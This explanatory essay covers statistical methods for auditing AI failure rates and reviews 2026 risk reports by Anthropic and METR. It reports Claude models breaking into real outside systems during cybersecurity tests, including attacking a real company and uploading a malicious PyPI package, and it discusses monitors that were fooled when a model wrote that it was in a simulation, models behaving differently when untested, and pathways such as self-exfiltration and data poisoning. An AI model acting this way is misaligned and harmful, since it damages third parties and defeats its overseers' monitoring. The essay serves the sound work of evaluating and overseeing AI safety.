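The fastest conclusions took 15 to 25 cases, and they came from the oracle. This fits the arithmetic, since a well-chosen bet against a subgroup with 62.5% accuracy, the middle of the second range, takes a little over 20 cases on average. The paper's headline figure of "as few as 20 observations" therefore describes how quickly an auditor can confirm a large fault after finding it. It gives little information about how long the search takes, and with a budget of 40 no system could pass that quickly. Milder faults take far longer to confirm, and even the best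 bet against a subgroup with 80% accuracy, which is still a failure mode, would need about 330 cases, more than the experiment allowed.

None of the methods reported a failure mode when none existed. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, which is within the promised 5%. The adaptive auditor took longer than the fixed ones to pass these sound systems because it was better at finding the weaker subgroups.

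The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from hospital notes. Human experts had labeled 81 notes in 28 categories, or 2,268 items. The system agreed with them on 88% of items overall, but only 58% in the worst category. Agreement fell below the 83% threshold in 11 of the 28 categories. The team ran 40 simulated audits of up to 400 items each.

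The same way of betting again detected the problem most often and with the fewest items, apart from an auditor that was given a list of the weak categories. Without this list, the adaptive auditor learned to sample those categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. Results were similar in a third experiment, on photographs of 200 bird species with simulated errors. All the auditors were automated, so the experiments don't show how well human experts would do.

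### What the guarantee does not cover

Betting limits false rejections, but no betting strategy can give the auditor evidence from failures that never appear. A run of 100 random trials will usually contain no failure if the system fails 1 time in 1,000.

The definition of a failure mode also leaves out rare failures. Suppose a system fails on 0.75% of all inputs. Even if all these failures fall within a single subgroup that makes up 5% of inputs, the system gets 85% of that subgroup right, so it has no failure mode. Yet it fails 75 times as often as a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows. A system could correctly pass this audit and still be far too dangerous for some uses.

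Searching can help with rare failures if they cluster. Suppose a model fails 1 time in 10,000 overall, but all its failures concern one topic, which accounts for 1 prompt in 1,000. Within that topic it fails 10% of the time, so an auditor who thinks to test the topic has a 95% chance of seeing a failure within 29 trials. To report this as a failure mode, though, the auditor would have to lower the minimum subgroup size from 5% to 0.1%, and subgroups that small are much harder to find.

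The guarantee also depends on random draws within each subgroup. An auditor may choose any eligible subgroup but may not handpick the worst case in it, because a system that meets the threshold on average can still fail on that case every time. In one version of the GPQA experiment, the auditor usually picked the question with the lowest predicted accuracy. That did no harm when there was no failure mode, because every question then had at least an 85% chance of a right answer. For a real model, it could cause false alarms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when auditors write their own test cases, and say the conclusion should then refer to the cases the auditor generates.

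A biased judge can defeat the guarantee altogether. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to translate a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate at which a judge flags answers:

flagged rate at the limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × limit,

where TPR is the share of true failures that the judge flags and FPR is the share of acceptable answers it flags by mistake. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the judge misses half the failures but raises no false flags. A system exactly at the limit is then flagged only 0.5% of the time. If the auditor bets as though the judge were perfect, the all-or-nothing bet passes this system 22% of the time instead of 5%. Staking half is worse, because the stake now grows on average and the system is certain to pass eventually, typically after about 2,000 trials. The freedom to continue gives the bias as much time as it needs.

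Feng, Shen and colleagues correct for this by checking the judge against a small set of human labels and allowing for the uncertainty in its estimated error rates. Their main example uses a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from the judge. This is much harder for rare failures. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, estimating that rate with a standard error of 1 in 10,000 takes about a million answers checked by humans.

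If the model changes during the audit, the new version needs its own bet before it can pass. Suppose the auditor has staked everything on success and seen 200 clean trials, so the stake is about 7.5. The developer then installs a new version that fails 2% of the time. If the stake carries over, the new version needs only 99 clean trials to pass and has a 14% chance of getting them. With a new stake, it would need 299 and have about a 0.2% chance.

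Carrying the stake over can be valid when the goal is to raise alarms. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents tests that can handle changes to the model or the population during monitoring. If the null hypothesis is that the system stays within its limit throughout, a twentyfold gain is evidence that the system exceeded it at some point, although the gain alone doesn't show which version was at fault.

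Detecting the change is a different task. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, add a new unit of money at every observation, so that there is still new money to bet on a change late in the stream. But adding money weakens the guarantee. An alarm threshold of 20 no longer limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. It only ensures that, on average, at least 20 observations pass before a false alarm, and this holds only approximately because the method estimates normal behavior from a limited sample. A monitor that should average 10,000 observations between false alarms needs a threshold of about 10,000.

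### What the freedom to stop costs

A betting audit can use about as many trials on average as a fixed plan, but it can't guarantee a result by a set trial. Suppose a system fails 1 time in 500 and the limit is 1 in 100. A fixed plan of 628 trials that tolerates two failures passes this system 87% of the time. An auditor who stakes 80% on success has passed it by trial 628 only 71% of the time. But 47% of these betting audits end at trial 373, and the average is about 620 trials if the auditor can continue as long as necessary.

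Published comparisons show the same pattern. In one example from *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a fixed test needed 2,676 observations for 95% power. The anytime-valid test had 73% power if the analyst looked once, at 2,676 observations, but it needed 1,806 on average when the analyst could stop at any time. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) report that anytime-valid confidence intervals tend to be 1.5 to 2 times as wide as ordinary ones, but that tests that stop early need about as much data on average as a fixed plan, or less.

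A sequential test loses more power when the number of observations has a fixed maximum and the tester doesn't know the effect size in advance. In *Anytime Validity is Free*, Koning and van Meer (2025) give an example with 100 observations in which the ordinary test has 91% power. A sequential likelihood ratio test has 79% power if the tester knows the true effect, and 47% if the tester has to learn it from the data.

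Koning and van Meer argue that a tester who knows the maximum number of trials in advance can avoid this loss. After each observation, the tester calculates the probability that the ordinary test will reject at the end if the null hypothesis is true. This probability is anytime-valid and ends in the same verdict as the ordinary test. The all-or-nothing safety bet is an example. After k clean trials, a system at the 1% limit has a probability of 0.99^(299 − k) of completing the 299-trial audit without a failure, and this probability rises by the same factor of 1/0.99 with each clean trial. A tester can convert an audit that tolerates one failure in 473 trials in the same way, and it then needs fewer trials after one failure than any of the cautious bets in the table.

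The drawback is that the verdict may not be certain until the last observation. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) lets the tester reject once the running probability crosses a high threshold, set by simulation to keep the overall error at 5%. In the paper's main example, where the null hypothesis was false, this test stopped after 384 observations on average. In a separate comparison, with the maximum raised to 510 observations, it had 91% power and a betting test had 44%. To match the ordinary test's power, it typically needed a maximum sample only about 2% larger.

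Safety audits for rare failures would gain less from such early stopping, because each clean trial adds so little evidence. With a threshold of 95%, the 299-trial audit could stop only about five trials early. An auditor who knows the maximum number of trials they can run should therefore probably plan for that number and use one of these converted tests. Betting is more useful when nobody can set a maximum, as when several teams add trials over months, or when the auditor is looking for a fault common enough to show up within a few dozen cases.

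## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and METR's reviews

Developers of the most capable AI models have to judge the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, and only some of their evidence comes from counted trials. Anthropic makes such judgments in reports it issues periodically under its own safety policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, runs to 186 pages and covers the models that existed on July 15, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model known only as Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, agreed that the risk was probably low but thought the evidence too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

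### Eight claims about misalignment

The section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" concerns a model with powerful access inside an organization using it to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight ways a model could do this, such as by sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, or copying itself out of the company's control.

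For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

expected harm = probability that it exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic applies this to misalignment it knows about and to two unknown kinds. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behavior on many kinds of inputs, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. The table sorts the evidence for each claim by type.

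| Claim | Main support | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions | Counted trials |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Known misbehavior seemed aimed at finishing the task | Observed cases, judgment |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, training experiments, alignment tests | Earlier models, counted trials, judgment |
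| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar to claim 3, but weaker | Earlier models, counted trials, judgment |
| 5. Safeguards would probably limit harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Tests of monitors, reasoning about repeated attempts | Counted trials, judgment |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Claim 1 | Judgment |
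| 7. The eight pathways cover the threats well enough | Looking for other pathways | Judgment |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | It would be difficult, and few people have a motive | Judgment |

Covert capabilities are a model's abilities to evade the company's oversight undetected. Anthropic acknowledges that if claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too, because they rely on the absence of observed misbehavior as evidence that there is none.

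### A clean record of earlier models

Part of the case for claim 3 resembles an audit that found no failures. Anthropic argues that it trained its earlier models in similar ways and would have noticed severe pervasive misalignment in them, but found none. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) also drew on experience with prior models.

If each model counts as one trial and Anthropic found no case among 20 earlier models, a number chosen for illustration, the 95% upper bound on the share of such models that are severely misaligned is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. The bound rises to 28% if Anthropic would detect only half of all cases, and to 70% if it would detect one in five. Even with perfect detection, ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence would take 299 models with no cases.

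Models from one company are not independent trials either. If the 20 models came from only five substantially different training methods, the upper bound on the share of methods that go wrong would be 45%. The similarity can also help, since a good record under one training method is evidence about the next model trained that way. But new models are usually more capable, and Anthropic lists a sudden change in behavior with scale as one limitation of its argument. Medical regulators face a similar difficulty when they judge an updated product from trials of the old version.

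Anthropic also gives reasons besides this record. It deliberately trained some models to misbehave across many situations, and the misbehavior was easy to see. It thinks severe misalignment would be unlikely to appear in use without some sign during training. Its alignment tests before release also provided many opportunities to detect misalignment. Anthropic thinks each of these reasons alone makes the problem unlikely or somewhat unlikely, and that together they make it very unlikely.

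Combining the reasons this way works best if they could fail separately. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% probability that a model is severely misaligned, and each of four independent checks cuts the odds to a third of their previous value. The probability falls to 0.3%. Now suppose that one in ten severely misaligned models could hide well enough to pass all four checks. The checks then lower the probability only to 2.7%, and no number of further checks with the same weakness could bring it below 2.4%.

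The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that Anthropic would probably know about pervasive misalignment. He is more worried about context-dependent misalignment, because a model might misbehave only when it is confident nobody is testing it. Anthropic concedes that its models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks.

### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organization.

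In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

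Six failures in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 1 in 23,500, with a 95% interval from 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800. The interval assumes independent runs, but the four Opus 4.7 runs repeated one exercise and hit the same target. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs gives a rate of about 1 in 47,000, with an interval from 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. At a rate of 1 in 23,500, a test of 1,000 runs has a 96% chance of containing no failures.

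The same behavior was common under other conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access on in its own cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of the 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 36%). That rate is about 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's search. Ten such runs would have had a 90% chance of revealing the problem.

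The two rates measure different things. Anthropic's figure averages over several models and many exercises, most of which may have given the model no reason to look for a real target. A few dozen runs of the right exercise would have been more useful for finding this fault before release than 100,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic admits that it saw no sign of misalignment this severe in its audits before release. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the intended limits.

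### How much the search could miss

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Nobody at the company knew about this incident when Anthropic rated the risk very low in February.

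Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a filter had flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, which is almost meaningless as a failure rate because the total includes training runs, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to hacking.

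Finding all four known incidents is also weak evidence that the search is thorough. A search that misses 53% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The test was also not blind, because Anthropic already knew about the four. The company could learn more by planting staged incidents in the transcripts. If it planted 59 and reviewers who did not know about them found them all, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss would be 5%.

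Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic would notice a dangerous model, given that it overlooked these break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic supports claim 5 by arguing that a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, so monitors would likely catch at least one. Suppose monitors cover 80% of attempts and catch half of those they cover. They would catch a single attempt 40% of the time, but at least one of ten independent attempts 99.4% of the time.

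Attempts are not independent if a monitor misses them all for the same reason. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this. Anthropic's new live monitors, however, reliably caught such behavior, and the filters on Claude Fable 5, a version for general use, would have blocked all three of the original incidents.

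Coverage can also be lower than a company intends. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran these chats without its filters for blocking help with biological weapons.

### Anthropic's changing explanation

In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet access. It also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognized its target was real. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it warned against concluding much from three isolated incidents.

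Anthropic's September assessment supported the warning. When Anthropic restarted the newest model from various points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, and the model kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. The company now calls the behavior misaligned and attributes it to recklessness and biased reading of the evidence.

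Anthropic still considers the incidents limited. In each run, a single copy of the model pursued the task it had been given, without hiding its actions or working with other copies. The company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. By its definitions, the record supporting claim 3 still has no failures. Under a stricter definition that counted all four models as failures, the illustration above would have 4 failures in 20 and an upper bound of 40%.

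The incidents did affect the overall rating, which Anthropic changed from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures. The company's response, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), includes more thorough monitoring, more secure test environments and new requirements for outside partners.

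Anthropic has also built a test that recreates the misconfigured exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

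On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

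Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which means they doubted the assessment's statistical power. As with the 100-trial audit, a pass may well be correct, but the assessment adds little evidence that it is.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on the February report's section about automated research. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from such research was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use, which METR criticized for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no."

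One answer can matter a great deal in a small survey. Suppose 20 people are asked whether a model can do their job, and 19 answer "no" and one doesn't reply. Counting the missing answer as a "no" gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of similar staff who would say "yes." If the missing answer was a "yes," the bound is 22%.

### What small outside tests could not bound

If the case for low risk depends on limited capabilities, those capabilities have to be measured. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them focused on research and development, to try to quickly set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, although it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound with these tasks and would need more hard ones.

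Even if Mythos 5 had failed all 38 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate for similar tasks would still have been 7.6%. The actual problem was that the model did too well. Adding hundreds of tasks of the same difficulty would have measured its success rate at that level more precisely, but would not have shown how much harder a task would have to be for the model to fail.

METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on past trends and limited information from Anthropic, and said it would need more time, evaluations and information to be more confident.

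METR (2026) had 10 business days of API access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. It ran only a few evaluations and relied mainly on background trends and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

Ten days is very little time to look for rare failures in long tasks. If each run took a day and METR ran 20 at once, it could finish 200 runs. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.5%, which is 150 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. METR was not trying to set such a bound. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 later that month used five tasks over another 10 business days. METR (2026) stated that it did not assess the model's alignment or check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

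These measurements may become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited therefore becomes both weaker and harder to check as models improve.

### The early-warning threshold

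METR examined automated research again in the autumn, with far more information than before. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

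These findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Such a warning works better if Anthropic presumes that a model has crossed the threshold until the evidence shows otherwise, since a false alarm leads to some extra precautions, while missing a real crossing loses the time the warning was meant to provide. Under that presumption, METR's finding would be reason enough to respond.

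According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had also revised the wording of the threshold since its previous report. Mowshowitz doesn't much object to the new wording, but he argues that companies should honor their thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, because otherwise they will be tempted to find reasons why a crossing doesn't count.

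In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) considered it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. The summary records observations from September 23 and refers readers to METR's later assessment of Anthropic, which used much more internal information.

### Access for outside evaluators

METR's October review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. A veto right creates the same problem as letting a developer report only the audits it passes, because readers never see the reviews that the company blocks. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, which removes this doubt about the October review.

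In October, Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and METR expected different terms to govern its future work. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended on the missing material. The November review, which had more access, also reached the less reassuring conclusion about the threshold. This is consistent with the idea that access improves an evaluator's power to find problems, but two reviews of different subjects can't establish it.

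Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. It can therefore look for incidents that Anthropic's own searches missed, which it could not do in a 10-day test of a new model.

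## How often to test for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. A trial therefore counts as a failure when the model succeeds at the task. Developers have to repeat these tests because a model can become more capable during training and afterwards, when someone gives it better tools or finds a better way to prompt it. Testing more often shortens the time a new danger can go unnoticed, but on a fixed budget it makes each test smaller.

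### Anthropic's changing intervals

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) said it would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of training. Effective compute is a measure of training that counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. The company would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

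The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If a model fell just short of triggering the warning at one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. This left some room for training to continue while the evaluations ran.

The plan proved hard to follow. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024, the company lengthened the three-month interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. It explained that testing every three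 months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones, and that nobody could yet predict confidently how large the buffer should be.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy sets deadlines for these reports but no longer sets a fixed interval between the tests behind them. Each report may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. By the time the next report appears, readers may be relying on information that is seven months old, unless a separate analysis has come out in between.

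### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

OpenAI has tried to keep up with faster releases by combining "scalable" evaluations, which it can run for every release, with occasional deeper studies that check whether the scalable ones still work (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second document to explain how it complies with Californian and European law.

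Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company decides every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models. It skips the update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under European rules. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed. Skipping an update because a better model is coming is harmless only if that model arrives on time and gets a full assessment of its own.

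Developers can sign the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and run lighter tests at trigger points that they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. Under Measure 7.6, they update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions like those in OpenAI's framework.

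A developer shows that a model is "similarly safe or safer" by comparing it with a reference model whose risks the developer has already judged acceptable. If the developer changed the reference model at every release, small increases in risk could add up, as with updates to medical software. The developer should therefore keep the same reference model until another has been through a full assessment.

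Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, identifies capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations as the core of its approach and says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 the company added another kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but criticizes the continued reliance on internal judgment.

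### Rules without an error rate

Neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's governance framework sets a minimum number of trials or a maximum chance of passing a dangerous model. The European code comes closer by listing large enough samples and statistical power as signs of a valid evaluation, but it gives no numbers. A signatory could therefore report a test's power and still choose one that misses a dangerous model half the time.

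When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI in effect presumes danger. It has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. It also regards the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but without a stated error rate, an outsider can't tell how much evidence it takes to overturn the presumption.

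Anthropic's 2023 policy included a scoring rule that can be used to calculate an error rate. In tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own, the model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in 10 attempts, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. The policy listed five placeholder tasks, so a model had to pass three to reach the threshold. Anthropic counted one success in 10 as a pass because it expected that a developer could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate.

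If attempts are independent, however, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has only a 65% chance of passing each task. It would stay below the threshold in 23% of evaluations, even though the rule was meant to catch such models. With 30 attempts per task instead of 10, it would stay below the threshold less than 0.1% of the time. A developer can do this sort of calculation for free before running a test.

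### One year, 12,000 trials

The effect of the schedule is easiest to see with a fixed budget. In this illustrative example, a developer can afford 12,000 independent trials a year on one kind of failure, and fails the system if any trial in an audit fails. The system never fails at first, but at some random moment its failure rate jumps. If audits are T months apart and each has a probability q of detecting the change, the average delay before detection is

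T/2 + T × (1/q − 1).

The first term is the average wait until the next audit, and the second is the extra time lost when audits miss the change. With n trials per audit and a new failure rate of p, q is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows the average delay in months for three sizes of jump.

| Schedule | Trials per audit | Jump to 1 in 100 | Jump to 1 in 1,000 | Jump to 1 in 10,000 | Upper bound after one clean audit |
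|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 0.3% |
| Quarterly | 3,000 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 0.1% |
| Yearly | 12,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 0.025% |

If the failure rate jumps to 1 in 1,000, monthly audits find the problem almost five months sooner than a yearly one, although each monthly audit has only a 63% chance of detecting it. Weekly audits would reduce the delay only from 1.1 months to 1.0, because at 1,000 trials a month, the first failure takes a month's worth of trials to appear on average, however the developer spaces them.

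If the rate jumps to 1 in 10,000, the testing schedule hardly matters. Detecting the jump takes most of a year under every version of the plan, and only more trials or more informative ones would shorten that time.

Large audits do better in the last column of the table. A clean monthly audit is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, so it can't rule out a jump to 1 in 1,000, even though the monthly schedule is good at catching one. Small, frequent audits are useful as alarms, but a developer who wants assurance has to pool their results. Twelve clean months together give the same upper bound as one clean yearly audit, 0.025%, but the bound applies to the average failure rate over the year. If the developer replaced the model in December, only December's 1,000 trials tested the new one.

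All three schedules also produce too many false alarms. If the developer tolerates a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the system fails at exactly that rate, 12,000 trials will produce at least one failure about 70% of the time. Spreading the trials out makes no difference, since a single failure in any of them raises an alarm. A developer who stopped using a system after any failure would have to withdraw acceptable systems in most years, and would soon be tempted to explain the failures away.

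### When capabilities keep growing

A sudden jump in the failure rate is a reasonable model for a faulty update or a broken safeguard. Dangerous capabilities often grow more steadily, so a developer can set a warning threshold below the dangerous level, although it is hard to decide how far below.

The worst case is a model that scores just under the warning threshold on the day of a test. Its true capability may be somewhat higher than the test indicates. It then keeps growing until the next test, and grows further while the developer puts safeguards in place. The threshold therefore has to satisfy

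warning threshold = danger level ÷ (measurement error × growth between tests × growth while responding).

Suppose capability doubles every four months. In the six months between tests, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or 2.8. If the developer then needs two months to respond, capability grows by another factor of 1.4. Suppose also that tests can understate a model's ability by a factor of two. Multiplying these factors gives 8, so the developer has to set the warning threshold at an eighth of the dangerous level.

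The table applies this to METR's measure of the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a human expert would need. The figures, including the danger level of 40 hours, are again illustrative.

| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 11.9 hours |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 8.4 hours |
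| 6 months | 2.8 times | 5.0 hours |
| 12 months | 8 times | 1.8 hours |

The less often a developer tests, the earlier it may have to start taking precautions. With tests every six months, the threshold is three doublings below the danger level, so the developer may have to start a year before the precautions are needed. With monthly tests, it may have to start about seven months before.

The four-month doubling time is close to a measured one. METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. At that pace, capability would grow 2.6 times in six months, which puts the warning threshold for six-monthly tests at 5.5 hours. But the estimate is almost a year old, and later models have been harder to measure. In June, for example, METR could not set an upper bound on the abilities of Claude Mythos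 5. A cautious developer should probably assume faster growth. Frequent testing makes a plan less dependent on getting the growth rate right. If capability doubled every two months, the threshold would fall to 1.25 hours for six-monthly tests, but only to about 7 hours for monthly tests.

The formula assumes smooth growth, but Anthropic's risk report lists a sudden change in capability as one way its own assessment could go wrong. A developer can partly allow for this by acting on forecasts as well as test results. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if the company either observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly caused by AI itself. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

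*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a document from the day before said the company's newest model, taken alone, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true. But METR had thought it plausible that the models of July 15, almost four months earlier, had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If they had, the forecast came after the event it was supposed to predict.

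### Calendar or events

Testing at fixed intervals is simple and easy for outsiders to check, but it gives less protection as progress speeds up. Anthropic's policy uses a ninefold increase in effective compute over a year as an example of normal progress, and an 81-fold increase as an example of doubled progress. Over six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the normal pace, well within the sixfold buffer of the 2023 policy, but ninefold at the doubled pace, so a model could pass from below the warning level to beyond the dangerous one between two tests. Testing after every fourfold increase would adjust automatically, with a test every 7.6 months at the normal pace and every 3.8 months at the doubled pace.

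OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes an even faster case. One sign that a model has reached the company's highest threshold for self-improvement is a generation of progress about every four weeks, sustained for several months. At that pace, deciding every six months would mean one decision about every six generations.

Testing triggered by events can also catch a problem before it reaches users. Suppose the developer in the earlier example releases four new versions a year and runs 3,000 trials before each one. If a new version raises the failure rate to 1 in 1,000, the test has a 95% chance of detecting the problem before release. The same number of trials on a fixed quarterly schedule would detect it an average of 1.7 months after release.

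But someone has to notice the event and decide that it counts. Anthropic does its extra analyses if it determines that a model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks, and OpenAI runs its lighter tests if it has reason to think that the risk has changed. A company under commercial pressure could put off either judgment. A trigger based on training compute is more objective but can miss improvements that need little compute. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning were already producing new capabilities with less training than before. Some important events also happen outside the company, such as when users of a released model find a better way to combine it with other software.

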